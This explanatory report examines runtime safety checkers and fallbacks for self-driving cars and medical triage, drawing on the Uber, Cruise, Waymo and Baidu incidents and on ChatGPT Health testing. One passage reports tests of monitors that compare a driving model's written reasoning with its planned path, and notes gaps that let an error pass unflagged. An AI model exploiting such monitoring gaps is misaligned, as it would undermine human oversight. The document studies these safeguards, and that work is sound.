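A lidar's beams spread apart with distance, so a low object far away can fit between two of them. Waymo's public recordings come from a lidar with 64 beams across 20 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 11 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 42 centimetres apart at 75 metres. Bansal and colleagues prove that the detector always finds an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the software's settings.

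This sets a maximum speed. A car travelling at speed v that takes L seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a needs vL + v²/(2a) metres to stop. That distance must be no longer than the distance at which the detector is certain to find the obstacle. For a car with a 32-beam lidar that brakes at 7.5 m/s², Bansal and colleagues calculated a limit of 17.7 m/s when the obstacle is the back of a saloon car, which they took to be 0.75 metres high. The limit implies certain detection from about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres.

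Fog shortens the range. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts it to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With the same brakes, the limits are:

| Conditions | Certain detection from | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 21 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Haze | 10 m | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |
| Dense fog | 1 m | 3.6 m/s (13 km/h) |

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings, with 7,565 labelled objects that the car might have hit. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found every one. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in the other ten the detector had split a vehicle in two. This is encouraging, but the same vehicle appears in many consecutive frames, so the test covered far fewer than 7,565 different objects.

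They also made Baidu's Apollo software miss a car ahead in a simulator. Below the speed limit, the checker did as well as a car that braked from the first moment. Above it, there were more collisions, as the theory predicts.

The guarantee doesn't cover oncoming or crossing traffic, and the lidar can miss transparent or very absorbent surfaces. The checker can only brake to a stop, and it handles only one kind of fault, an obstacle missing from the main software's list. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the main software misses it, the checker brakes. Once the main software detects the deer, the checker releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. Bansal and colleagues chose this because avoiding the deer may cause a worse collision with other traffic, and a detector that can't tell a deer from a lorry can't make that choice.

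### Which learned outputs a checker may use

A checker that doesn't know where the lanes are will also brake for obstacles beside the car's path. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues let the checker use some of the learned software's outputs to avoid this. Whether the guarantee survives depends on how the output is connected to the learned obstacle detector that the checker guards:

- Independent outputs neither feed the obstacle detector nor depend on it. Lane detection is their example. If only the obstacle detector fails, the lanes are still right and the checker brakes as before, so the guarantee survives.
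- Upstream outputs feed the obstacle detector, as a shared step that prepares the sensor data does. A fault there can make the detector miss an obstacle and mislead the checker about the same obstacle, so the guarantee is lost.
- Downstream outputs depend on the obstacle detector, as the planner's do. Using one would create a loop, which the proof doesn't cover. Bansal and colleagues exclude these outputs without showing that they are unsafe.

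A checker that uses the lane output prevents fewer bad plans when lane and obstacle detection both fail, even if the two outputs are independent. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to any component that uses the faulty output, the car's plan goes wrong 75% of the time with no checker, 50% with a checker that ignores lanes, and 62.5% with one that uses them. Even the checker that ignores lanes can't do better than 50%, because bad lanes still mislead the planner. Bansal and colleagues accept the added risk of using lanes because a car that has its lanes wrong is unsafe anyway, much as a car with broken brakes is.

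That argument is reasonable, but "independent" here means only that no data flow from one function to the other. Both can still fail on the same inputs. Suppose the obstacle detector misses a critical obstacle once in 100,000 situations and lane detection fails once in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 100 million situations. If low sun causes half of the missed obstacles and also hides the lane markings, both fail together once in 200,000, or 500 times as often. In the experiments, a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, which makes shared failures more likely.

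The researchers recorded how the network drove on an empty road and replayed its commands with an obstacle in place, as if it had missed the obstacle. The lane-aware checker braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, eased off the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes and ignored the rest. They ran each combination ten times:

| | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle beside lane |
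|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| With checker, no lane information | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With checker and lane information | 0 | 0 | 7 |

No car hit the obstacle beside the lane. Cars that finished took about 15 seconds with either checker and 10.5 seconds without one. Lane information removed most of the needless stops but not the delay. The researchers ran the tests in clear daylight without other traffic and assumed correct lane detection, so they measured the benefit of sharing lane information but not the risk from errors in it.

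A separate experiment on nuPlan addressed the stops in the car's own lane. The checker sent the missed obstacle's position to the planner, which could replan before the checker braked. The car finished 29 of 39 runs. TransFuser++ can't accept obstacle positions from a checker, so nobody has yet tested both forms of cooperation in one car.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

A checker can also fail when the sensors have detected the obstacle. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds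 before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. The software then kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Travelling along the next lane, or standing still |
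| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changing labels did more harm because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so it lost track of where she had been. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 6 metres between the first and the second-last row of the table, which is enough to show that she was crossing the road. The software also treated unknown objects as stationary, and its design didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

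The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and two more design rules took effect. One delayed braking for a second while the software checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. The other rule allowed maximum braking only if it could still prevent the collision. By the end of the delay, maximum braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded a warning and began to plan a gentle slowdown before hitting her at 63 km/h.

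Braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car had about 22 metres left, could not have stopped it in time but would have reduced the impact speed. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would have hit at about 56 km/h. Under the higher limit Uber adopted after the crash, with the same maximum braking, it would have hit at about 37 km/h.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. Volvo's brake module also had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. The companies avoided this unclear authority, which the cautious camp warns of, by turning off a safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, with its braking starting 1.4 seconds before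 the impact. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, the Volvo also avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed down a lot.

Bansal and colleagues count Tempe among the crashes that motivated Perception Simplex, but their checker probably would not have prevented it. The checker brakes when an obstacle is missing from the main software's list, but the woman was on Uber's list, with the wrong label and the wrong predicted movement. She was also crossing the road, which their guarantee doesn't cover. Volvo's braking system would probably have worked because it assessed the danger independently instead of checking whether Uber's software had detected her.

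The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators.

The crash supports the argument for end-to-end learning that hand-designed software discards information the sensors have recorded. It doesn't show that removing the rules would have been safer, since Uber repaired the fault by changing them. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, considered that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and braked even if it could only soften a collision. Uber and Volvo also changed the radar frequencies and agreed on priorities between their systems, so Volvo's braking could stay on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started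 braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

### Separate sensors and a narrow connection

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a second channel built to avoid such conflicts. The test vehicle's main system uses roof sensors. The second channel is a monitor that runs on a small computer, with its own lidar low at the front, fixed decision rules and authority to brake. The main system sends the monitor only its planned path, and the monitor sends back only warnings and brake requests.

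The monitor uses the path to find the strip of road the car's body will sweep over, including its corners in a bend, and checks that strip for obstacles. In simulated turns with an obstacle at the outer edge, the monitor detected the obstacle every time and prevented every collision. With a simpler strip that had slanted sides, it detected the obstacle too late, and with another simple strip, it often missed the obstacle. The monitor brakes if something is in the strip or a moving object is about to enter it. It usually waits for several lidar scans to agree, so that a single noisy measurement doesn't stop the car.

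The planned path is the only input the monitor still shares with the main system. If the main system sends an outdated path, or the car doesn't follow the one it sent, the monitor checks the wrong strip of road. Sharing a path makes the monitor much less dependent on the main system than sharing a list of objects would, and engineers can test this dependence by comparing the path with the car's actual movement.

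Other designs divide the sensors differently. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover whose cameras serve only the learned controller. The monitor and the backup controller use only lidar, which software reduces to three distances: ahead, 45 degrees left and 45 degrees right. The driving guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested uses cameras to recognise familiar objects and radar to detect any solid object, including animals and debris that the network never learned to recognise. It ignores radar signals from outside the planned path, because braking for every solid object by the roadside would make the car useless.

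### When the checker is itself learned

A learned checker can recognise things that a geometric check can't, such as a police officer's hand signal or a child about to run, but engineers can only test it, not prove it sound. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one critical obstacle in a million, they need about three million independent test cases without a miss.

Several learned networks can check one another. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that requires most of the car's separate learned perception paths to confirm each object in a defined zone. If three paths each miss one object in 1,000 and fail independently, two or more miss the same object about 3 times in a million. If a tenth of their misses have a common cause, such as fog or a gap in shared training data, this rises to about 100 in a million. A majority vote can also discard a real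 pedestrian whom only one path has detected, so the car has to drive more cautiously when the paths disagree.

The information a learned checker receives can matter more than its size. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that judge whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its planned path, and scored them by F1, which here balances missed mismatches against false alarms. A small language model with lane information scored 0.71, while the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 with only the raw path. Opus 5.5 with lane information had the best score, 0.82, and every monitor with lane information did better than a rule-based one. But if the driving model misses a pedestrian, its reasoning and path may both leave the pedestrian out and still match, so this kind of check could miss the error.

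Proofs can also depend on learned behaviour. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses data to estimate how large the perception module's errors can get, then corrects the module's output while the car drives. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe. The other 12 still failed because the errors went beyond the estimated range, so the proof's assumption about the module did not hold.

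The authority given to an AI-based checker such as Waymo's validation layer matters as much as how the checker works. If it can only reject plans that a sound geometric check has already accepted, it can't weaken that check's guarantee, although it will add false alarms. If it can overrule a geometric check's command to brake, the car's safety depends on the learned checker being right.

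## Driving: is there a safe action to fall back on?

Bansal and colleagues' safety guarantee assumes both that the checker detects every obstacle and that the car always has a safe action left, so detecting every obstacle is not enough to keep the car safe.

The fallback action in driving is usually a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops where it is or pulls over and stops. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name implies more than the definition requires. The standard defines the resulting "minimal risk condition" as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another action would be safer.

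Cruise's robotaxis had several fallback manoeuvres and chose between them based on how much of the car still worked. With a moderate fault, the car pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving software, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If it lost all of that software, it braked quickly to a stop in its lane. A car with a more severe fault was therefore more likely to stop in traffic.

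How dangerous it is for a car to stop depends on the road. Suppose a lorry is travelling at 80 km/h, its driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, and it brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 83 metres to stop. If a bend hides a stationary car until the lorry is 60 metres away, the lorry hits it at 54 km/h. If the car stopped on a quiet side street instead, it would do almost no harm.

### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

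On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise commissioned a law firm's investigation of the accident and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and gave both to the California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Parts of the technical analysis are blacked out. Koopman, who researches the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, used the two documents to reconstruct the timeline and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise in the best possible light.

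The woman was crossing against the signal. She had walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, blocked by oncoming traffic. A Nissan with a human driver, who later fled, hit her there and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
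| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

Koopman reads Exponent's figures as showing that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. But Exponent says in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's crash.

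The second movement is easier to judge. The software correctly detected that the car had hit something, then had to choose between two responses based on what it had hit and where on the car the impact was. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a serious collision, or stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic, after a less severe one.

As a precaution, Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so it didn't matter that it had lost track of whether the object was a pedestrian. The problem was the location of the impact, which the software took from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and chose the outermost-lane stop.

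The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this choice should have kept it there. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on the car's map, and the software calculated that the car still had to move over. The car dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped only because her body held back a wheel, and the software registered the uneven wheel speeds as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have driven as far as 30 metres.

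According to Exponent, the car would have stayed put if either the impact location or the map had been right. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. The fallback did what its designers intended for a minor side impact, but it acted on wrong information about the situation. Leveson describes accidents of this kind, in which no component fails.

The car also had better information than its fallback used. One of its cameras showed her lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software had tracked her for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. Koopman concludes from this that the car shouldn't move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath it.

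Koopman also argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact and saw the car already pulling over. Cruise's cars had drawn heavy criticism for stopping in San Francisco traffic, and Koopman suspects that this pushed the company's designers to make the cars clear the lane quickly.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, according to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. In its recall notice, Cruise explained that a fault could make a car wrongly pull over after hitting what NHTSA's filing describes as "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground".

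### Robotaxis that waited for permission

Two years later, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem in the same city, when they stayed still for too long. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and can usually cross it on their own. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. From about 5 p.m. the requests came in much faster than usual, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

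Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. In more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, so somebody had to fetch or move it in at most 64. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Three weeks earlier, its representative had declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

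*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, cites 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

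The city says it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and it believes its busy staff reported too few incidents. Even so, the ambulance alone shows that a fallback can harm people who are nowhere near the car. A designer who counts only the risk to passengers and nearby traffic will set r, the harm of one fallback, too low.

The human fallback failed because many cars needed it at once. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening, with ten requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. If a power cut raises requests to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are stopped in the road and the next one will wait five minutes. The stopped cars also cause congestion, which can lead to more requests.

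Waymo says it set up these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and that they worked well in smaller outages. It kept the rule as its fleet grew, much as a confidence cut-off can stay in use after engineers replace the model they tuned it for. Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and agreed that the city's emergency crews have to move too many stopped robotaxis.

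### When the whole fleet stops, and when cars don't stop enough

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, a traffic officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026). Police suspected a system failure. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says the failure triggered safety stops, although the cause was still under investigation the next day.

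A passenger named Lu was stuck in a robotaxi for nearly two hours in the middle of Wuhan's Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The car's emergency call system kept disconnecting. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis. If the cause was a single shared fault, the number of cars that stop together depends on the size of the fleet, however rarely any one car fails.

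In July 2026, NHTSA announced that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Its letter to developers, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), describes two opposite failures. Some cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into active emergency scenes. The regulator calls the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", which means that the system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Koopman uses the same term for the Cruise accident.

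Waymo's recalls of November 2026 concern cars that were not cautious enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A rule that made unsure cars wait longer might have helped with the hand signals, but it would have made things worse during the December power cut. A power cut can require cars to wait at one intersection and go at another on the same street. In San Francisco, police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car had to stay stopped until an officer waved it on, while at others it had to treat the dark signal as a four-way stop and go.

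### The time a person needs

Many designs fall back on a person, either in the car or working remotely. Exponent's analysis of the Cruise accident divides a driver's response into noticing something, recognising it as a hazard, deciding what to do and doing it. In a simple situation, most drivers complete all four steps within 1.5 seconds when an obvious hazard appears directly ahead. At 20 m/s, the car travels 30 metres in that time.

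That figure is for people already driving and watching the road. Someone who has been supervising software may first have to look up and work out what the car is doing. The one-second braking delay in Uber's software before the Tempe crash was too short for that, and too short even for some alert drivers to react. A handover that short adds no real protection and delays braking.

A remote worker takes even longer to respond. Cruise's staff connected quickly, but a car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in five seconds. Remote staff can therefore do little about an emergency in a moving car. This fallback works only if the car can first stop somewhere it can safely wait for help.

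It also needs enough trained people. Senator Edward Markey investigated the companies' remote operations and found that their policies and qualifications for these workers "vary widely", and Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the San Francisco power cut showed the need for regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

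Koopman thinks Cruise removed the safety driver from its cars too early, and that a person on board could have prevented the dragging. That seems right about the dragging, since anyone in the car would have noticed the impact and kept the car still. It is less clear that a bored supervisor would have prevented the first collision.

### Safe commands, impossible trip

A car can also run out of good options through a series of commands that are each safe on their own. Suppose a robotaxi has enough charge for 30 kilometres and its depot is 24 kilometres away. It meets four road closures, one after another, and each adds 2 kilometres to the trip. No detour brings it near another vehicle, so a checker that looks for collisions accepts all four. The trip is now 32 kilometres, so the car will run out of charge before it reaches the depot.

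Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this problem in a simple highway simulator. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. The researchers then injected faulty high-level commands, such as one that makes the car skip a checkpoint. Their monitor handles each command in this way:

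1. It predicts where the command will take the car over the next few steps.
2. At each step it checks the driving: the distance to other vehicles, the time left before a collision and the distance to the road's edge.
3. It also checks whether the car can still complete the trip from there.
4. If any step fails either check, the monitor rejects the command, and a simple controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

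They ran each design 108 times:

| Monitor | Trips completed | Rate of detecting trip faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex design that checks driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Checks the trip's rules at the present moment only | 44% | 41% |
| Looks ahead at both driving and trip | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex design detected none of the trip faults because it wasn't built to look for them. The monitor that checked only the present moment detected many, but usually too late for the car to recover, so the car completed no more trips than it did without a monitor. Looking ahead let the car complete more trips. It also helped when a small learned model chose the commands, raising completed trips from 28% to 75% in 36 runs.

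The monitor that looked ahead still failed in 30 runs, and in every one of them the fallback had taken over at some point. In 24 of the 30, the car also broke a driving-safety limit. Slowing down in the current lane doesn't help a car in dense traffic that has to reach a checkpoint on the other side of the road. The monitor was late or missed the fault in nine runs, so better detection would have helped in some, but most needed a fallback that could do more than slow down. The simulator is very simplified, so the percentages are weak evidence about real roads, but a guarantee about collisions still doesn't cover whether the car can finish its trip.

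### The price of needless interventions

Robotaxi companies worry about needless braking, as Uber did before the Tempe crash, but there are few public figures on how often it happens on real roads. Tsai and Hariri measured something similar in simulation. On trips without an injected fault, their monitor rejected 8% of sound commands when it looked four steps ahead, the setting they recommend.

This rate is uncertain because it was 11% at six steps and 2% at eight, and the published averages appear to come from about six runs per setting. The rejected commands also made the vehicle slow down in its lane, which is much milder than emergency braking.

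In the accounting formula, the monitor's false-alarm rate is f = 0.08. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is harmful, as in the report's first example, and that the monitor catches every harmful command. Out of a million commands, it would correctly reject 100 and needlessly reject about 80,000. Only about one alarm in 800 would be real, so the monitor would reduce total harm only if one fallback did less than an 800th of the harm of an uncaught error. Easing off the accelerator on an open road probably meets that condition, but braking hard in front of a close lorry probably doesn't.

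If the monitor judges one command a second, a rate of 8% means almost 290 interventions an hour. To limit needless emergency stops to one per 1,000 hours, the monitor could wrongly reject at most one sound command in 3.6 million.

The formula can also help decide when a car should wait for remote help. Cruise counted the October accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If a car waited for a remote operator after every collision with a possible pedestrian, it would wait rarely, usually for a few seconds, and one necessary wait would outweigh a great many unnecessary ones. When traffic lights went dark, the same precaution applied to thousands of crossings in one evening, and each waiting car lengthened the wait for the others.

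## Medical triage: can fixed warning-sign rules catch the emergencies a model misses?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In the accounting formula, a miss is under-triage, such as telling someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week, and a false alarm is over-triage, such as sending someone with a cold to hospital. The cautious fallback is to send the patient to the emergency department, which can fill up.

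### Asking about the gravest causes first

England's health service uses a rule-based system, NHS Pathways, for its 111 phone line. Call handlers without clinical training read out questions, and each answer determines the next question. NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes three modules:

1. Module 0 looks for emergencies. The call handler asks whether the patient is conscious, breathing, choking or having a fit. A caller can also declare a well-known condition such as a heart attack or stroke, because callers who do so are often right. A serious enough answer sends an ambulance and ends the questions.
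2. Module 1 starts with a picture of the body. The call handler selects the area of the main symptom and asks the questions for that area, beginning with the most serious.
3. Module 2 is for clinicians, who take over when a call becomes too complex or when they need to check an earlier assessment.

Triage software typically follows this order, according to *CDS API developer guidelines*. A long call is therefore usually a good sign. On 111 online, where patients answer the same system's questions themselves, the NHS tells users that the more questions they are asked, the less likely they are to have a serious problem.

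The rules only have to establish that a dangerous cause is still possible. They never produce a diagnosis, which would take much more knowledge. Senior clinicians from the medical royal colleges scrutinise the questions and have supported changes such as better identification of strokes, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. One limit is that NHS Pathways assesses only the symptoms present at the time of the call, according to NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*.

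### One chest pain, three designs

A 58-year-old man has had a tight chest for half an hour. He is sweating, the ache reaches his jaw, and he thinks it is indigestion. (He and the numbers that follow are invented.)

If he phones 111, he gets through Module 0, since he is conscious and breathing and doesn't say "heart attack". The call handler then selects the chest as the site of the problem. If an early question asks about sweating or spreading pain, he will get an ambulance if he says yes, even if he blames his dinner. But if he gives his stomach as the main problem, the call handler asks a different set of questions, and the result depends on whether those also check for heart trouble.

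A probability-based symptom checker compares a patient's symptoms with a database of conditions. Suppose a man has chest pain, sweating and jaw pain, and 2 in 100 similar men with chest pain are having a heart attack, which is odds of 2 to 98. If sweating is twice as common in heart attacks as in the other causes of chest pain, and jaw pain is two and a half times as common, the checker multiplies the odds by 2 and by 2.5 to get 10 to 98, or a probability of about 9%.

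Indigestion is still far more likely, so a checker that acted on the most probable cause would send him to a pharmacy. A checker that sent everyone with at least a 5% chance of a heart attack to hospital would include him. Somebody has to choose that 5% threshold, so this design contains a hand-written rule too. The multiplication assumes that the two symptoms are independent, so 9% is too high if they tend to occur in the same patients.

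Newer products put a language model in front of either design. The man types that his chest has been tight since dinner, he feels a bit clammy and it must be the curry. The model has to recognise "clammy" as sweating. If it passes chest tightness and sweating to a set of warning-sign rules, as Noora's model does with its symptom list, a rule for that combination sends an ambulance, but if it passes "indigestion" instead, no rule applies.

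He also hasn't mentioned his jaw. Without that symptom, the probability-based checker calculates odds of 4 to 98, about 4%, and tells him to see a doctor soon. The model can prevent this by asking about other symptoms. The telephone-triage system that Janiszewski and colleagues built has an advantage here because the nursing guideline determines which questions need an answer.

### What ChatGPT Health missed

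On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises the public on how soon to see a clinician. Within days, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York were testing it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 descriptions by changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played the symptoms down or raised a false alarm, which gave 960 answers.

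Three physicians had set the right level of care for each description. In half of them only one level was acceptable, and ChatGPT Health did worst at the two extremes:

| Correct advice | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

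ChatGPT Health made a serious under-triage error when it told 33 of the 64 emergency patients that they could wait a day or two. Its over-triage was fairly mild. It gave 83 of the 128 patients who could have stayed at home more urgent advice, mostly to book a doctor's appointment, and sent none of them to an emergency department.

That 52% comes from only two conditions, though. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In further tests on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it recognised the emergency in all 128 answers. The under-triage rate across all six conditions is 17%, and the rate among real users would depend on which emergencies they have.

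The model's explanations for its wrong answers are the best argument for fixed rules. In the asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but then played this down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the other case, it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but recommended treatment outside hospital, although the condition is always an emergency. All five of those errors came in the versions with laboratory results, some of which the model treated as reassuring.

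So the model had the decisive fact but gave it too little weight. A rule that sends every patient with suspected ketoacidosis to hospital would have corrected all five answers, and a rule for patients whose rescue inhaler has failed four times would have corrected all 28. Noora's design is suited to preventing this kind of error because its model reports symptoms but does not determine how much they matter.

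Such rules are easy to write after seeing the errors. Rule writers probably think first of stroke and anaphylaxis, which the model already handled. The model failed when the danger lay in how the illness was developing, and a rule can account for that only if it uses information about the last few hours. A system that assesses only the symptoms at the time of the call could make the same mistake.

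Reassurance from other people also affected the answers. When two levels of care were acceptable, a remark such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious or a false alarm raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the evidence that these remarks made the advice less stable is stronger than the evidence that they made it less cautious. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an effect that would matter to patients.

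The study tested one small model, gpt-5-mini, and made it choose a triage level from a single message. In ordinary use, the model could have asked questions or told the patient what to do if their condition got worse. Later models may do better.

### A crisis notice with an unreliable trigger

ChatGPT Health can also show a banner that links to a suicide crisis line, as a safeguard around the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner often failed to appear. In one case, a 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 answers to that description alone, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, although the patient was in the same danger.

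They then expanded the test to seven scenarios, each with and without findings. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 descriptions. It appeared for one of the six in which the patient was actively considering suicide and had a method in mind. It was more reliable for a patient who had not thought of a method.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its trigger works, but judging by the laboratory results, it probably depends on a learned component or on the message as a whole. A program that only searched the patient's message for certain phrases would have reacted the same way both times, because the patient's words hadn't changed. A phrase list would also miss some cases. One patient only wished not to wake up, and people can express that wish in many ways.

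Under the accounting formula, this safeguard should respond to even the slightest sign. A needless banner takes the reader only a glance, so r is close to zero and a high false-alarm rate is tolerable, at least until people learn to ignore the banners.

Other models' crisis responses are also patchy. *Large language models for late-life depression* compared 90 answers each from ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model Doubao. ChatGPT under-triaged 10% of cases, Gemini 16% and Doubao 22%. They over-triaged 8%, 9% and 11%, respectively. In the 30 cases that called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one 12 times, Gemini 8 times and Doubao 4 times.

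### The patient's description as an interface

Everything so far assumes that the system receives a good description of the illness. Patients have to write that description. It is an interface, like Noora's symptom list, but nobody has specified what it must contain.

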